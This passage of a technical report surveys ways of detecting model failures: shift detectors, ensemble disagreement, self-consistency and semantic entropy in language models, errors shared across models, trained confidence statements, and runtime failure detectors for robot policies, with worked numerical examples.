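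A developer could also try to prevent the failures by adding shifts to the simulator. An existing version of TabPFN was trained on simulated data whose rules change over time. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on their 14 datasets and found that every shift that harmed the ordinary version also harmed this one. On three datasets, it was less accurate than the ordinary version.

### How many alarms would be real?

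Suppose 1% of batches are harmful and the rest have no shift. In 10,000 batches, a detector that catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a 5% false-alarm rate raises 95 real alarms and 495 false ones, so about one in six alarms is real.

A smaller proportion of alarms would come from harmful shifts if benign shifts were common. Suppose another 10% of batches have benign shifts like those in the comparison. CALD with TabICL would raise about 430 alarms on those 1,000 batches and 445 on the 8,900 without a shift, so about one alarm in ten would come from a harmful shift. For the MMD test between old and new features, the proportion would be about one in fifteen.

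A stricter threshold would help. If it lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, two thirds of the alarms would be real, assuming there were no benign shifts and the detector still caught 95% of the harmful batches. It would probably catch fewer, and the rank-based rule would need at least 199 reference batches to reach a 0.5% false-alarm rate.

Even if only one alarm in six is real, that may be good enough if responding to an alarm takes little work. People could label every case in the flagged batches and measure the model's accuracy. For 590 batches of 128 cases, that means about 76,000 labels instead of 1.28 million for all 10,000 batches. But labelling a single batch would reliably confirm only a large drop in accuracy, such as 12 percentage points rather than 5, because the standard error for one batch is about 2.7 points if the model is normally 90% accurate.

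## What do ensembles and repeated answers reveal about a language model?

CALD retrains part of a network, which nobody outside the developer can do with a commercial language model. Ensembles and repeated sampling need only a model's predictions, so they are more common ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty. Both compare predictions with one another instead of with data. If the predictions differ, at least one is probably wrong, but if they agree, the comparison can't show whether they are all right or all wrong in the same way.

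### What disagreement measures

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. In the classic version, a developer trains the same network several times, with different random starting weights and a different order of training data. Doing this with a large language model takes a great deal of computation, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. With late branching, the members share the first part of their training and then continue separately. With LoRA, the members share one trained network whose weights stay fixed, and each adds its own small set of trainable weights. Researchers can also combine models that different companies have already released.

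The usual measure of disagreement relies on entropy, which is the average of −log *p* over the possible outcomes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A yes-or-no forecast of 50% has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a forecast of 100% has an entropy of zero. The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

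Many researchers treat the first part as aleatoric uncertainty and the second, known as BALD, as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two models forecast that a delivery will arrive on time with probabilities of 90% and 80%, but deliveries of this kind are on time only 30% of the time. The average forecast, 85%, has an entropy of 0.423 nats. The entropies of the two forecasts are 0.325 and 0.500 nats, which average 0.413, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.010 nats. Users usually read the average entropy as chance in the outcome and the disagreement as gaps in what the models have learned, so they would conclude that the models have almost nothing left to learn about these deliveries.

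The error of the average forecast is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true rate:

0.3 × log(0.3/0.85) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.15) ≈ 0.77 nats

This is more than 75 times the disagreement. The disagreement depends only on the forecasts, so it would be the same if the true rate were 85%. Outcomes would reveal the error quickly. If the forecast of 85% were right, only about one in 7,400 sets of ten deliveries would have three or fewer on time.

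### Visible and invisible error

Ensembles are still useful if real models differ from one another more than these two do. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of language models' error an ensemble can detect. They divide the error as follows:

average error of a member = spread + error that remains after pooling

Error here means loss above the minimum that the randomness of text allows. The spread is the amount by which pooling the members' predictions reduces the error, and the paper calls this the visible part. The invisible part is the error that remains after pooling, including every mistake that all the members share. The paper's preferred pooling method averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one. For the deliveries, this gives a forecast of 86%. The members' average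 error is 0.808 nats and the pooled error is 0.798, so the spread is 0.010 nats and only about 1% of the error is visible.

Ravanbakhsh and his co-authors examined several families of public models, including some whose members differ only in their random seed. They also paired models from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen and trained small models that predict text one character at a time. In each family, as the number of parameters *N* grew, the visible part of the error fell roughly in proportion to *N*^−γ and the invisible part roughly in proportion to *N*^−α. The last two columns of the table, calculated from these exponents, show how much of each part would remain in a model ten times as large.

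| Models | γ (visible) | α (invisible) | Visible error left | Invisible error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 76% | 53% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 63% | 47% |
| DataDecide, C4 data | 0.162 | 0.240 | 69% | 58% |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 0.152 | 0.256 | 70% | 55% |
| Character-level | 0.082 | 0.170 | 83% | 68% |

The invisible part shrinks faster, so an ensemble of larger models detects a larger share of the error, but this share grows slowly. If 20% of the error were visible at one size of Qwen, these exponents imply that about 26% would be visible at ten times that size. The trend also depends on how unpredictable text is, which nobody knows exactly, and under some plausible estimates the share hardly rises.

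The absolute spread gets smaller as models grow, so a developer who chose an alarm threshold for an ensemble of small models would probably miss more cases by keeping it for large ones.

The spread was larger on specialised text than on ordinary text, sometimes several times larger, which is what a detector of unfamiliar inputs needs. The specialised text consisted of tunes in a text notation, chemical structures, chess games and computer-checkable proofs. But as models get larger, tokens that are hard to predict also account for a growing share of the spread on ordinary text. A high value may therefore come from a difficult passage rather than an unfamiliar subject.

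The cheaper ensembles detect much less. In experiments with the character-level models, the share of spread lost to late branching was approximately

0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

By this formula, members that share the first tenth of their training lose about 31% of the spread that independent models would have. Members that share half lose 63%, and members that share nine tenths lose 82%. LoRA ensembles had a quarter to half the spread of full copies that branched at the same point, 62.5% of the way through training. They would therefore keep roughly 8% to 15% of the spread of independent models.

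The researchers also tried rewarding the members for disagreeing. This increased the spread, but each member became less accurate, which cancelled most of the benefit.

### Asking one model many times

Asking one model the same question repeatedly takes the fewest resources of any substitute for an ensemble. A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so its answers can differ. In *self-consistency*, a developer collects several answers and returns the most common one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) points out that the method was meant to improve accuracy, but developers now also use the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence.

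Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work for sentences, because "Paris" and "They signed it in Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. *Semantic entropy* solves this by first grouping the answers by meaning. A language model, or a smaller network trained for the purpose, judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they belong to the same group. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, and

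semantic entropy = −sum over groups of *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a treaty was signed. Six answers mean Paris, three mean Vienna and one means Geneva. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

If all ten answers were worded differently and we didn't group them by meaning, the entropy would be log 10, or 2.30 nats, and the model would look far less certain than it is. With grouping, the entropy would be zero if all ten answers meant Vienna, whether or not Vienna is right.

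A score of zero does not even show that the model is certain. If a model departs from its usual answer 10% of the time, ten answers will still all agree 35% of the time.

Semantic entropy became well known in 2024, when Farquhar and colleagues published a study of it in *Nature*. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the study as showing that semantic entropy can detect *confabulations*, including on previously unseen questions. Confabulations are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, so they are only a subset of a model's false statements. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects to the score itself because the probabilities a model gives to its answers can change a lot when the model is slightly perturbed.

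Semantic entropy can also be high for reasons other than ignorance. If someone asks "Who won the race?", the answers may vary because the question doesn't specify a race. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores can pick out such questions. The test used 1,971 questions from AmbigQA, 1,141 of them ambiguous, and three small ensembles of language models. Average member entropy, disagreement and their total all had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Another score, based on how much generated clarifications of the question changed the answers, reached 0.60 to 0.67.

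On another set of questions, damaged to make them ambiguous, the ordinary total-uncertainty score did almost as well as the new score, but it still could not show whether to ask the user for clarification or look up a fact. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise object that most uncertainty scores for language models measure only total uncertainty, so a user can only accept or reject the answer.

### The same wrong answer every time

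The most serious weakness of repeated sampling is that a model can make the same mistake on every attempt. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. For each question a model got wrong, they collected 15 more answers. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer.

They then tested how well several methods could tell these errors from correct answers, using trivia and science questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The second range is low partly because the researchers selected self-consistent errors for the agreement among their answers, and correct answers can hardly agree more. A more informative finding is that varying errors became much rarer in larger Qwen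 and Llama models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly.

Ding measured how often a model's repeated answers agree but are wrong. In a graduate course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, in runs of 50 answers to the same question. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its GPQA runs, and on those runs its most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, but when it did, its most common answer was wrong only 36% of the time.

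The participants did not record which version of each model they used, and some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. In a smaller rerun with recorded versions, GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but they were no more accurate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered each of 48 questions ten times. Its answers had high agreement on 88% of the questions, and it was wrong on 36% of those.

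Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content as before on only 35% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. The test used 48 questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Shuffling the options between attempts would be an easy way to expose false agreement on multiple-choice questions.

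When a model's most probable answer is wrong, taking the most common of many sampled answers is less accurate than taking a single one. Suppose a model chooses the right option 30% of the time, one wrong option 45%, and the others 25%. The most common of several hundred answers will almost always be wrong. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that taking the most common of 64 answers lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a minority of questions.

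The probability of the final answer did not help much either. When Qwen gave an answer that differed from its usual one, the letter it chose was typically at least 700 million (about e^20.4) times as probable as the next best letter. By then the model has already written out its reasoning, which presumably determines the letter. These margins gave some information about which answers were right across different questions, but Bahuguna found no clear difference between the margins of right and wrong answers to the same question.

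Most of these models do not reason at length before answering, as newer ones do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning directly with two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without it using the same weights. The measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. For example, if a model gives six wrong answers, of which four are "12" and two are "15", this probability is

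(4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) ≈ 0.47

Reasoning increased it for both model sizes on all five benchmarks, by a median of 0.13. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Wherever there were enough problems to compare, the increase also appeared on those that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without, so it was not only because reasoning left harder problems unsolved.

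Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model will therefore encounter fewer errors, but repeated sampling is less likely to expose those that remain. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, Althoubi found none in which giving more weight to confident answers was reliably better than counting all answers equally.

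In long answers, one false statement can make the next one look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, computed semantic entropy for false claims by four small Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. This is probably because once a model has written that a fictional battle took place, the details become easier to predict. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. These averages cover only false claims, so they do not give a detection rate, but a threshold just low enough to catch first errors would miss many of the later ones.

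### Asking other models

When one model repeats a mistake, a different model may not make it. In an example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote three programs for the same task. All three wrongly considered only the numbers from 1 to *k*, so their semantic entropy was zero. Adding two programs from other models in the ensemble revealed disagreement.

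Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score that needs only the text of the answers. It has two parts:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

cross-model disagreement = average similarity among the model's own answers − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

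A model's total uncertainty is its disagreement with itself plus any extra disagreement with other models. If its answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another and 0.40 to other models' answers, its self-disagreement is 0.05 and the extra disagreement is 0.55, so its total uncertainty is 0.60. If the other models make the same mistake in the same words, the similarity to their answers is also 0.95 and the total is only 0.05.

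The researchers used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks such as answering questions, translating and summarising. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so each method used ten answers. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task. The gains were largest on HotpotQA (0.15), which requires combining facts from several documents, and CoQA (0.14), which consists of questions in a conversation. Total uncertainty also improved the AUROC for OpenAI's GPT-4o on short factual questions from 0.59 to 0.70, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.53 to 0.58.

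Disagreement between models was most informative when a model's own repeated answers agreed most. In the 5% of cases where those answers varied least, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier methods used a second model only when the first model's uncertainty seemed high, so they would have missed these cases.

The practical gains were smaller than one might expect from the AUROCs. If a user discards the 20% of HotpotQA answers with the highest self-disagreement, 66.2% of the rest are correct. Discarding by total uncertainty instead raises this to 69.2%. The method also works less well when a question has many good answers. Two models can write different but equally valid summaries of a news article, and the score counts the difference as uncertainty. The gain was also limited on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.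 Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to variety among the valid answers, but the gain would also be limited if the models had learned the same misconceptions.

### When the models share the mistake

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error. This figure is encouraging, but it is low partly because the denominator includes questions that the much larger Llama answered correctly.

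Studies find much more overlap when they count only questions that both models got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

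Suppose model A gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and model B gets ten of those wrong plus ten that A gets right. If they give the same wrong answer to six of the ten questions they both get wrong (60%), an alarm that goes off whenever their answers differ will catch 14 of A's 20 errors and wrongly flag ten of its 80 correct answers. If they gave the same wrong answer to all ten, the alarm would catch only ten of A's errors.

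Models' errors can overlap more on specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Disagreement between models can still reveal many errors that voting doesn't correct. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, while the vote was wrong on 15.7%. So for about 90% of the vote's errors, at least one model had dissented with the right answer. Flagging every question with any dissent would catch them, but with 15 models it would probably also flag many questions that the majority answered correctly.

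Forecasts seem to overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the overlap comes from chance in the events themselves rather than a shared fault. Two perfect forecasters would both give a 30% chance to an event with a true probability of 30%, and their errors would be identical whatever happened. But human forecasters face the same random outcomes, so chance alone doesn't explain why the models' errors are so much more alike.

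Models from different companies can also share errors that they make confidently. Ding found 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on ten of these, when about five would be expected by chance, and both usually gave that option repeatedly. GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models tested were all wrong on six of the 46 questions compared, though some of those six may be faulty.

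Choosing models that differ more reduces their shared errors somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how different 38 models are by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. If two models' answers compressed together take up little more space than one model's answers alone, the models share many patterns. The paper corrects this measure for how often each character appears, then compares it with the models' shared errors on ten other benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance would produce, the most similar pairs of models averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, on average. Differences in the meaning of the answers hardly predicted shared errors (0.141 against 0.139).

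### Stated confidence

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. Models not trained for this usually overstate their confidence on average, and stated confidence isn't clearly better at identifying errors than agreement among a model's repeated answers. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement among its answers. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the model gave a usable number on only 39 of the questions.

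Training can make stated confidence much more accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state a confidence *p* after each answer, with a reward of 2*p* − *p*² if the answer was right and −*p*² if it was wrong. Like Hathidara's reward, this is highest on average when the stated confidence equals *q*, the true chance of being right. The highest expected reward is *q*², so the model also gets more reward by answering correctly more often.

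On factual questions, training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model's confidence was above 0.7 in 88.6% of its wrong answers before training, but in only 3.9% afterwards. Besides lowering its confidence overall, the model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.166, while a model that always stated 36% would have a worse score of about 0.23. The training needs questions with known answers, and the results do not show whether the stated confidence would stay accurate on very different subjects.

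### No direct comparison with a predictive check

No published experiment seems to compare semantic entropy, ensemble disagreement or stated confidence with a predictive check on the same language tasks. The closest work is *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021), which runs posterior predictive checks on ensembles of neural networks but predates semantic entropy. The analyst picks a random member of the ensemble, uses it to simulate a label for every input, and computes the expected calibration error on those labels. After repeating this many times, the analyst compares the simulated errors with the error on the real labels.

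The same procedure would work for the two delivery models, with the number of on-time deliveries as the discrepancy. For 100 deliveries, the simulated total would be around 90 or 80, depending on the model picked. The real total would be around 30, so the ensemble would fail the check even though its members nearly agree. The result would be less clear with only a few deliveries. According to the 2021 paper, a wrong model can pass every check when the test set is small.

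Repeated sampling and predictive checks would probably catch different faults. For example, a model that gives "similar" and "different" a probability of 50% each for every pair of questions passes a predictive check on its answers. Repeated sampling still shows that it is guessing, because the entropy of its answers is close to the maximum of 0.69 nats.

Repeated answers mostly miss the fault in a model that gives its preferred answer a probability of 95% but is right only half the time. Ten repeated answers all agree 60% of the time, and their entropy is low in most other cases. A predictive check that scores only the answers detects this fault easily.

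Semantic entropy scores a single question and needs no labels, while the generative predictive p-value scores a whole task and needs labelled examples. Sampling ten answers to each of 64 questions for semantic entropy produces 640 short texts, fewer than half of the 1,480 examples that the p-value required in the largest Llama-2 experiment. A fair comparison on real tasks would average semantic entropy over each task's questions, give both methods the same computing budget, and include a third method, counting correct answers on the labelled examples.

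## How do robots detect situations their policies cannot handle?

When a robot's software predicts the next sensor reading, it can compare the prediction with the real reading a fraction of a second later. Engineers have long used this comparison in a test called the *normalised innovation squared*.

Many robots estimate their position with a Kalman filter, which combines a model of the robot's movement with noisy sensor readings. Before each reading, the filter predicts its value and gives the prediction a variance, which covers both uncertainty about the robot's position and noise in the sensor. The *innovation* is the actual reading minus the predicted one, and the test computes

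normalised innovation squared = innovation² / predicted variance

If the filter's assumptions hold, the result exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. With a predicted variance of 1, an error of 3 gives a result of 9. A correct filter would produce a value at least that large about once in 370 readings. This is Box's predictive check applied to one reading at a time. The prediction uses only earlier readings, so it avoids the double use of data that weakens posterior predictive checks.

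At ten readings a second, a 5% threshold gives about 30 false alarms a minute, so engineers also average the result over many readings. If the real errors have 1.5 times the predicted variance, a single reading exceeds the 3.84 threshold about 11% of the time, which is hard to tell from 5%. The average over 100 readings lies between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of cases if the filter is right, but with the larger errors it exceeds 1.30 about 83% of the time.

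More and more robots run on neural networks that turn camera images directly into movements. Such a network, called a *policy*, outputs actions but doesn't predict sensor readings, so there is no innovation to test. Engineers can add a *world model*, a second network that predicts future observations, and compare its predictions with what the cameras record. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, mention several such detectors but consider them computationally demanding and noisy when the observations are images. A curtain moving in the background could cause large errors in the predicted pixels while the robot works normally. A Kalman filter allows for noise through its predicted variance, and a world model would need something similar.

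World models probably also miss some failures. A model that is given the robot's next movements can predict the results of a wrong movement as well as a right one. If a robot puts a cup in the bin instead of the sink, and the cup moves as predicted, the prediction error stays small.

### Testing the average cost of a task

A wrong action does show up in the outcome. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) compares a robot's results in new environments with an upper limit on its average cost in environments like those used for training. Each attempt has a cost between 0 and 1. For an arm that picks up objects, the cost is 0 if the grasp succeeds and 1 if it fails.

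The limit comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that bounds how much worse a trained system can do on new cases of the same kind:

limit = average cost in training + margin

The margin shrinks with more training environments and grows with how far training moved the policy from its starting point. In the grasping experiment, the researchers trained the policy on 500 simulated mugs and got a limit of 0.10, which holds with 99% probability. If the average cost over *n* new attempts is above the limit, then

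p-value ≤ exp( −2*n* × (average new cost − limit)² )

Three failures in three attempts give exp(−2 × 3 × 0.9²), or about 0.008. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the alarm went off after four bowls in simulation and three on a physical arm.

The formula works for any cost between 0 and 1, but this generality makes it less sensitive to smaller changes. Four failures in ten attempts give a bound of 0.17, which is too high to raise an alarm at the 5% level. If the cost is always 0 or 1, the designer could instead use the exact binomial probability, which is 0.013 and would raise an alarm.

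This test closely resembles a check of calibration-in-the-large, although the paper doesn't make the comparison. The difference is that it compares the average outcome with a guaranteed limit instead of the average forecast. Both checks need outcomes, and errors can cancel in both. Suppose 5% of the objects are bowls and the rest are mugs, and the arm drops every bowl but only 2% of the mugs. It drops about 7% of the objects overall, which is below the limit of 10%, so the robot could go on dropping every bowl without triggering an alarm.

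Testing a policy's costs has the advantage that harmless changes are unlikely to set off the alarm. Farid and his co-authors trained a drone to fly around obstacles, then moved it to layouts that looked different but were no harder. Two detectors based on the network's confidence flagged 100% and 98.6% of ten-flight batches, while the cost tests flagged 0.1%. The cost tests also detected strong wind from a fan. Detectors that use only the policy's output could not have detected it, because the policy received only depth images, which don't show wind.

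In another set of physical flights, with narrower gaps between the obstacles, ten flights were too few to raise an alarm, with the p-value bound at 0.19. The test also can't respond until the drone has done badly. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting the costs instead, so the alarm could come before the failure.

### Sampling several plans

An early warning has to come from the policy's own behaviour during a task. *Vision-language-action models* are policies built on networks already trained on images and text. They receive camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup and place it in the box". Many output a *chunk* of future movements, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the model plans again.

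Some of these models generate a chunk by starting with random noise and gradually turning it into movements. Different noise gives different movements, so a detector can sample several chunks and measure how much they differ. This is similar to sampling a language model repeatedly and comparing its answers.

Variance is a poor measure of this spread when there are several good ways to do a task. Suppose half the sampled plans go 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half go 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², although every plan avoids the obstacle. If the plans are instead spread evenly over eight positions between those points, the variance is only about 33 cm², but some plans probably hit the obstacle. Entropy ranks the two cases correctly, with 0.69 nats for two positions and 2.08 for eight.

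Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore sort the sampled positions into bins and add up the entropy over the steps of the plan. Their detector, FIPER, combines this entropy with a novelty score. To compute the novelty score, they take a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to imitate it on observations from successful runs:

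novelty = distance between the outputs of the two networks

The second network was trained only on familiar observations, so it usually imitates the first poorly on unfamiliar ones. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores, summed over recent steps, exceed their thresholds.

The tests covered sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object in simulation, and folding a rope and pushing a chair with physical robots. FIPER's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 78%, compared with 74% for entropy alone and 67% for novelty alone. On average, FIPER detected failures 30% of the way through the time allowed, later than entropy alone (25%) or novelty alone (18%).

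Another method, STAC, by Agia and colleagues, compares the plans a robot makes at successive moments. If its plans for the next second keep changing, something may be wrong. STAC took 42% of the available time, and its balanced accuracy was only 68%, partly because plans also change when a robot is choosing between two good options.

Requiring both scores to be high reduced false alarms. In its most accurate version, FIPER caught 91% of the failures but also flagged 35% of the successful runs. When either score was enough for an alarm, it caught every failure and flagged 95% of the successful runs.

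### Changing the weights instead of the noise

Sampled plans all come from the same network, so they may share its mistakes. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, keep the starting noise fixed and make small random changes to the weights instead:

changed weights = original weights + (*σ* / √*d*) × *A* × *B*ᵀ

*A* and *B* are narrow matrices of random numbers, *d* is the number of inputs to the layer, and *σ* sets the strength of the change. The detector compares the movements planned by the original network, which the robot always follows, with those planned by four changed versions. Its score is the variance among the five plans, averaged over movements and recent time steps.

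The method works like an ensemble but needs no further training. If the training data determined what to do in a situation, small changes to the weights should hardly affect the plan. However, the changed networks weren't trained separately, as ensemble members are, so their disagreement is only a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Lee and Har tested the method on 6,000 simulated runs in which they had changed the position or appearance of objects, or the surroundings. They also trained a physical arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. The arm succeeded in 30 runs and failed in 20.

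| Detector | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, physical arm | Balanced accuracy, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance after changing the weights | 0.866 | 76.0% | 0.862 | 82.5% |
| Variance of sampled plans | 0.814 | 71.2% | 0.803 | 80.0% |
| Entropy of sampled plans | 0.843 | 70.6% | 0.716 | 72.5% |
| Novelty, as in FIPER | 0.736 | 63.0% | 0.948 | 90.8% |

Changing the weights worked best on average in simulation, but novelty was clearly better on the physical arm. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely linked when a robot has only one narrow task. In simulation, sampling also gave earlier warnings, on average 49% of the way through a run compared with 56%.

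In one simulated failure, the robot picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been during training, although the plate had moved. Changing the weights exposed this mistake before the run failed. Sampling did almost as well on that group of tests (an AUROC of 0.943, against 0.961 for changing the weights), so a memorised movement does not always make sampled plans agree. On another group with moved objects, the variance of sampled plans had an AUROC of 0.484, about the same as guessing, while changing the weights gave 0.640.

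The method's performance depends heavily on *σ*. The best value was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the physical arm, where a value of 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than chance. Lee and Har chose the value for the arm using 20 successful runs and 10 failed ones, so in practice the method still needed some examples of failure.

Differences in run length may also make these detectors look better than they are. Failed runs tend to last longer because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found that detectors that add up their scores over a whole run, as Agia's group proposed, identify failures mainly by their length. The AUROCs in the table use the highest score in each run, which could have the same problem. Suppose the scores are pure noise, independent from step to step, and failed runs last twice as long as successful ones. A failed run then has a higher maximum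 than a successful one two thirds of the time, so a useless detector gets an AUROC of 0.67.

### Unfamiliar features and contradictory plans

Taking many samples is often too slow for a moving robot. VLA-FAIL, the detector by Seligmann and colleagues, uses two scores that need only one plan at a time. The first measures how far the network's internal features lie from their average on the training data:

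distance² = (features − mean)ᵀ × covariance⁻¹ × (features − mean)

For a single feature, this is the squared difference divided by the variance. The normalised innovation squared has the same form, but it compares an observation with a prediction for that moment rather than with the training data as a whole.

The second score compares the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out with the new plan for the same moments:

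inconsistency = average difference between the two plans / range of movement in the new plan

Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm, and the new one puts it at 10, 9 and 8 cm. The average difference is 3 cm and the new plan's range is 2 cm, so the inconsistency score is 3/2, or 1.5. If the new plan covered 30 cm, the same difference would give a score of 0.1. The detector then smooths the score by adding 10% of each new value to 90% of the previous result. One change of plan therefore has little effect, but the score climbs if the robot's plans keep changing.

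The researchers tested two models, X-VLA and the larger π0.5, on six physical tasks and a large set of simulated ones. The table gives some of the results as areas under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of runs that fail. That share differs between columns, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

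| Detector | Kitchen task, π0.5 | Drawer task, X-VLA | Simulation, π0.5 | Simulation, X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of features | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Inconsistency | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Either one (VLA-FAIL) | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Entropy of 32 plans | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| STAC, 32 plans | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

No detector is best in every situation, and STAC's results range from perfect to very poor. Inconsistency between plans works well as a signal when a confused robot makes jerky movements, but a robot that repeats a failed movement in an endless loop can produce plans that agree perfectly. Feature distance is more useful in that case, and also when the robot falls back on a default movement unrelated to the scene.

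Combining the two scores makes a very bad result less likely, but the combination can also do worse than the better score alone, as in the kitchen task. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score is high, while FIPER requires both. If each score has a false-alarm rate of 5%, VLA-FAIL's combined rate can be as high as 10%, while FIPER's can't exceed 5%. VLA-FAIL's main advantage is its speed. It lengthened each planning step from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5, while the methods that used 32 samples were too slow to run in real time.

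Some failures escape both scores. A robot may confidently stop halfway, or ignore its instruction and smoothly carry out a different task. If the kitchen looks familiar and the movements are consistent, the features and plans may both look normal. Seligmann's group suggest adding a separate vision-language model to assess from the video whether the robot is making progress.

### Learning from past failures

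A detector can also learn to recognize failure from examples. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, trains a small network to predict failure from the policy's internal features. Training requires recordings of both failed and successful runs, but each run needs only one label.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, point out a weakness in this kind of training. SAFE gives every moment of a failed run the label "failure", although a robot that drops a plate at the cupboard may have done everything right until then. Their detector instead learns to make the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one:

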